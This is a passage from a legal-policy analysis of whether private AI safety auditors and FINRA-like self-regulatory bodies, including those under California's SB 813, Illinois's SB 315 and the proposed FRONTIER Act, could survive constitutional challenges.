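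By January 2026 the bill had replaced the attorney general with a new state commission, and the certifiers had become IVOs. According to the Senate's floor analysis, an IVO could "adopt regulations as necessary." If that is accurate, this version would have given private bodies more rulemaking power than any other version. The wording may be a drafting error, since the May 2025 bill gave the corresponding power to the attorney general.

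The June version moved standard setting to a seven-member public commission, which would write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. Outside experts could propose advanced standards, but the commission would evaluate them. This left little basis for a private nondelegation challenge. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a different objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the normal procedures for making regulations.

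The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no commission. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

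No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, so *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

### One accident under three versions

In an example from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on public streets anyway. A pedestrian dies. Suppose instead that the pedestrian survives and sues both the company and the software's developer.

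Under the March 2025 bill, the pedestrian could prove that both defendants were careless and still lose. The certificate would protect everyone who developed or used the software, unless the pedestrian could prove intentional misconduct. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation, but that would not compensate the pedestrian.

Under the May 2025 bill, the developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, while the company that ran the cars would have no special protection. The pedestrian might try to rebut the presumption with internal test results showing that the developer knew about the fault. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would probably have changed few outcomes, though it might have encouraged some plaintiffs to settle for less.

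Under the enacted law, the developer can tell the court that someone audited the software under a standard identified by the state. That fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit. The pedestrian can reply that the audit examined the developer's paperwork and internal controls rather than how the car behaves at night. The judge or jury then decides how much weight to give the audit. The provision does not mention who hired the auditor or whether the result was good, so the pedestrian could presumably use a damaging audit against the developer.

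The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the 2025 shield, saying a company could already argue that it had followed industry standards. The enacted law leaves the pedestrian in roughly the same position as that argument would.

### Voluntary for whom?

Supporters presented the 2025 bill as optional for developers. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised it for encouraging voluntary cooperation between government and industry, but a pedestrian could not have opted out of the arrangement.

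No court has ruled on a shield of this kind, so its validity has to be inferred. The state's best argument is that legislatures may change the rules of tort law. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a federal cap on liability for nuclear accidents. If California could limit negligence suits against AI developers directly, it could arguably limit them only for developers that pass a safety review. This narrower limit would leave injured people better off than blanket immunity would.

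The pedestrian would answer that Congress set the nuclear liability cap itself and arranged a source of compensation, while SB 813 arranged none and let a private organization decide which developers were immune. That organization would probably have taken fees from the developers it certified, a conflict of interest similar to the one in *Bayside Timber*, where the rule makers stood to gain from weak rules. The attorney general could not modify a plan, which resembles the forestry board's limited role in that case.

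A shield also changes the usual due process problem, which is that a private body treats its competitors too harshly. With a shield, the harm comes from a certifier being too lenient, and it falls on an outsider.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Fathom argues that delegation is legitimate because government can license private overseers and revoke their licenses. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody supervises the certifier. It helps the pedestrian less, because revocation punishes the certifier after the accident. The coalition pointed out in its letter that the March 2025 shield would have applied even while the attorney general was moving to remove the certifier's designation.

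The March 2025 bill would therefore have faced a serious challenge under the California constitution and a less certain one under the Fourteenth Amendment. The May version was safer because a court would still have weighed the evidence about the developer's conduct. A delegation challenge to the enacted law would have very little basis, since an IVO's opinion binds neither the developer nor the court.

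### Illinois and Connecticut

In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was trying to persuade lawmakers in states beyond California to introduce bills for voluntary third-party testing.

Under Connecticut's pilot program, as under the enacted SB 813, a favorable assessment is only evidence, so the court still decides liability.

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would make audits compulsory for some AI developers, and by July the governor had signaled that he would sign it. The bill covers companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs and must report any material departures from the law. The attorney general can obtain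 the report. The law firm Akerman considers the bill intentionally modest and notes that it draws on private expertise the state may lack.

The Illinois audits are compulsory, but they give private bodies less public power than California's voluntary shield would have. An Illinois auditor reports its findings, but the bill does not let it fine the developer, block a model or excuse anyone from a lawsuit. The developer also chooses the auditor, which makes the auditor's access to the developer's files less like the racing Authority's searches but again raises the concern that auditors will be lenient.

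The bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which is a form of dynamic incorporation if private bodies write those standards. This poses little nondelegation risk while the audit only produces a report. The risk would grow if Illinois required a clean audit before a developer could release a model, because a private body could then change the conditions for release by revising its standards.

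## How could a law use private AI regulators and survive a constitutional challenge?

The safest federal law would let private bodies design tests, examine models and recommend action, while leaving binding standards and suspensions to public officials. This division would slow regulation. The main proposals of 2026 follow it to different degrees.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that AI companies pay for a new body to test frontier models. Testing would be voluntary at first, but the government could later require it for any model distributed in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the Trump administration for a body that would report to the SEC, but President Trump had not reviewed it as of July 21, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers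 Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Thomas had published a fuller design in April. Under it, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or revenue to join a single SRO. The agency would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors subject to the agency's approval.

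The Forum's rules would bind its members and could set, for example, a minimum testing period before release or a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety. In Thomas's example, a model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk, so its developer must run further tests before releasing it. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose fines. In extreme cases, the Forum could bar a company from operating.

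Thomas would give the agency the final say over rules and sanctions to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. But an agency can have the final say over a sanction either by approving it in advance or by hearing an appeal afterwards, and courts have treated these differently. Thomas describes an SRO that enforces its rules directly, "subject to appeal to the supervisor and then to federal court." This resembles the racing Authority's position, although Thomas also suggests that the agency could have its own power to enforce the rules, as the SEC does.

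The law could also be harder to defend in court because minor rule changes would take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them later. Thomas counts updates to testing benchmarks as minor, but a new benchmark could determine whether a company may sell its main product.

The other feature is the board. When Thomas wrote, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum. Congress would have forced xAI to obey a body that its competitors had founded and partly ran, which invites comparison with *Carter Coal*. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would do little to keep rivals out. But a rule can hurt one competitor far more than the others. For example, companies that sell access to models on their own servers could vote for controls that a company cannot apply once it has released its model's weights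 (its numerical parameters) for anyone to download.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies on competing IVOs and gives them no power to punish anyone. It began as part of a discussion draft they released on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Hadfield explained in the Washington Examiner that, under that draft, an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an IVO had found too dangerous.

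According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the sponsors then turned this part of the draft into a separate bill. The bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, subject to later court review. The sponsors introduced it on July 23. It was pending before two House committees on September 9, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The duty to hire an IVO covers only companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the system would work as follows:

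1. An Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements for assessments. Each organization that wants a license submits its proposed methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It also recommends corrections.
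4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
5. The Secretary can suspend the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A longer suspension requires a written finding, which the developer can challenge in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

This avoids most of the Fifth Circuit's objections to the racing law. An IVO cannot issue a subpoena or sue. If a developer refuses access, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The developer also gets no liability shield in return for a good report.

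IVOs also get liability protection, since an injured person could sue one only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This looks unwise, given that Hadfield and Clark partly blame immunity from liability for the credit rating agencies' failures.

It is also somewhat unclear how binding an IVO's advice would be. The bill requires a developer to respond to recommended corrections, but it does not plainly require the developer to make them. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If those rules made every recommendation binding, a developer would have a much stronger claim that the IVO was exercising public power.

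The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names Illinois's SB 315 as one of the bill's targets. California's SB 813 might survive preemption because it imposes no duty on developers.

### Would supervision be enough?

Some critics think a FINRA-like regulator for AI would be unconstitutional however closely an agency supervised it. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. The President appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. FINRA's staff write rules, examine firms and enforce federal law, but none of them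 were appointed in any of these ways. The SEC can already approve, revise or veto FINRA's rules, so giving an agency the same powers over a private AI regulator would not resolve Morgan's objection.

Courts have not gone this far. The Fifth Circuit addressed a similar concern about the racing Authority under the private nondelegation doctrine instead. In April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge to FINRA, according to Joseph Hoefer in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). If Morgan is right, Thomas's design fails, because the Forum would write and enforce binding rules. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable because officials would write its rules and issue its orders, and the Secretary, as the head of a department, may appoint an Under Secretary. A challenger could still object that IVOs conduct compulsory examinations, which Morgan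 lists among FINRA's public powers.

Kevin Frazier thinks supervision can cure the constitutional defect but may destroy the advantage of using a private body. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) uses the history of securities regulation as a warning. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation fell short often enough that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over private rules and discipline. Frazier expects an AI body to accumulate approvals and appeals in the same way, until it is about as slow as an agency.

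FINRA's experience is somewhat more encouraging. Thomas reports that its minor rule changes take effect on publication and that major ones often take a few months, which is much faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. But Thomas also says SEC commissioners struggle to keep up with the rule changes they are supposed to monitor. Some of the speed may therefore come from weak supervision.

Frazier would divide the work among several specialized private bodies, each under an agency with existing expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a body for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard for testing. The private bodies would test and audit. An agency would either order any suspension itself or review it promptly before it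 took effect.

That last rule, not the specialization, would satisfy the courts. A small cybersecurity body that could suspend models on its own authority would have the same defect as a large general one. Specialization might still make review faster, since the officials would understand the evidence. But a general-purpose model can raise cybersecurity and biological risks at once, so its developer would have to deal with several regulators. Frazier also warns that developers might shop for the most lenient regulator.

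Frazier's longer paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, takes the case for delegation seriously. According to its abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the American government. The abstract also cautions that advocates may not fully acknowledge the failures and constitutional barriers in the history of self-regulation.

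### A buffer against the president

All of these remedies give more power to federal agencies, and the president now controls those agencies more tightly. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held that the president may fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, despite a law restricting such removals. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that the decision rules out an AI agency whose leaders are protected from dismissal. Private regulators could restore some of the lost independence, since the president could not fire their staff.

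Wilf-Townsend's main example is the government's treatment of Anthropic. In June 2026, three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Secretary ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the models entirely. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail. An independent tester with access to the models could have helped outsiders judge whether the order was justified.

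The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much protection such a tester could give. An agency must be able to overrule the private body, and after *Slaughter* the president can usually replace the people who run the agency. A president who wanted to suspend a competitor's model or spare a favored company could often get that decision regardless of the test results. Wilf-Townsend accepts that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable and hopes only for a partial buffer.

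The FRONTIER Act would place modest limits on federal officials' power to restrict a model. They could do so on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure, and any suspension beyond the provisional order would require published reasons. But the Secretary could act without a referral from an IVO, and the bill might not cover an order that cited some other ground, such as export controls.

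### A 60-day suspension

Suppose Congress adopts something like Thomas's design. A developer releases a model before finishing a required test for biological risk. The private body demands the company's records, finds the violation and suspends the model the same day. The agency reviews the suspension 60 days later and cancels it.

The Fifth Circuit would probably rule for the developer. The private body investigated and punished the company before any official had considered the case, and the agency cannot give back 60 days of lost sales. The developer could ask the agency to lift the suspension in the meantime, but that might not help the private body's case. People the racing Authority punishes can make a similar request, and the Fifth Circuit still struck down its enforcement powers. The private body would have a better defense if the agency could take over the investigation or stop it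 at any point.

In the Sixth Circuit, a challenge to the whole law would probably fail because the private body could use its powers lawfully in some cases, such as by proposing a small fine that the agency reviewed before the developer had to pay. A developer whose model was suspended could instead challenge that suspension, but the Sixth Circuit has not decided such a case. The developer would cite *Alpine*, in which the D.C. Circuit blocked an expulsion that would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. The private body would answer that suspending one model is less drastic than expelling a firm from its industry, though the difference is small for a company that depends on one model.

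If the private body could only recommend a suspension, and the model stayed available until the agency approved it, both circuits would probably accept the arrangement. It would resemble the one in *Consumers' Research* because the recommendation would have no legal effect on its own. The Fifth Circuit might still object to the demand for records, which came before the agency was involved. Congress could address that objection by requiring the agency to authorize such demands.

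This version is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but it may put the public at greater risk. If the agency still takes 60 days, a model that really can help someone make a biological weapon remains available during that time. If the developer has released the weights, no later order can recall the copies.

If a law delays suspensions until the agency acts, the agency must be able to act within days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A developer that requested a hearing on day 10 would get a decision by day 40, and the order would expire on day 45 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a longer one. During that time, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could still lose six weeks of sales because of a mistaken order, but since a public official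 would have issued it, the developer would have to argue that the procedure was unfair rather than that a private body had too much power. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on an IVO's warning, which is a serious omission.

Congress could also require the agency's approval before release. Developers would then bear the burden of any delay, but this would be a licensing system. Fortune reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly said it does not want one.

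### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Defect it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency approves or rewrites standards | Private lawmaking | Private enforcement | Slower updates; the agency needs its own experts |
| Public official orders sanctions | Private punishment | Private investigations | A dangerous model may stay available during the decision |
| Prompt review after a private sanction | Long-lasting private mistakes | The sanction still begins without a public decision | Rushed reviews |
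| Independence from competitors | Self-interested regulation | Lack of supervision | Less inside knowledge of the industry |
| Voluntary participation | Coercion of developers | Harm to outsiders; antitrust | Risky developers can stay out |
| Making the body governmental | Private delegation | Appointments and due process | More presidential control |

An agency could approve standards without slowing down every update. It could approve a testing method and a passing score, then let the private body replace individual questions as models learn to answer them. Any change to the passing score would need the agency's approval. Officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and updates would keep some of the speed that Thomas wants.

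Prompt review is a weaker remedy than prior approval. Cutting the wait from 60 days to five would reduce the developer's losses, but the private body would still have suspended the model on its own authority. Five days may also be too short for a serious review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Officials in a hurry might therefore accept the private body's result without checking it.

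A private regulator has to be independent of its clients as well as their competitors. Keeping developers off its board makes it harder for them to write rules against a rival, but the regulator may still be lenient with the companies that pay it. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund and monitored them better, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its IVO and leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who could perhaps borrow some of these methods.

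Voluntary participation removes most of a developer's constitutional complaint, but only while the developer can realistically decline to join. Hoefer calls a later decision to make membership compulsory "the constitutional hinge," and points out that Congress did not generally require stockbrokers to join an SRO until 1983. The body Hassabis proposes could also become compulsory without any change in its staff or tests. A voluntary body also does not solve the competitive problem that Thomas wants to address, because a company can leave when the rules become expensive. If rival developers agree to delay products, they may violate antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the central legal limit on private self-regulation.

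Congress could avoid private delegation by creating the body itself and giving the government permanent power to appoint most of its directors, which would make the body governmental under *Lebron*. Letting the agency approve independent directors, as Thomas proposes, would not be enough. The directors would have to be appointed under the Appointments Clause if they held significant power, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them. Congress could still let the body collect fees from developers and pay market salaries, as Thomas proposes for an SRO.
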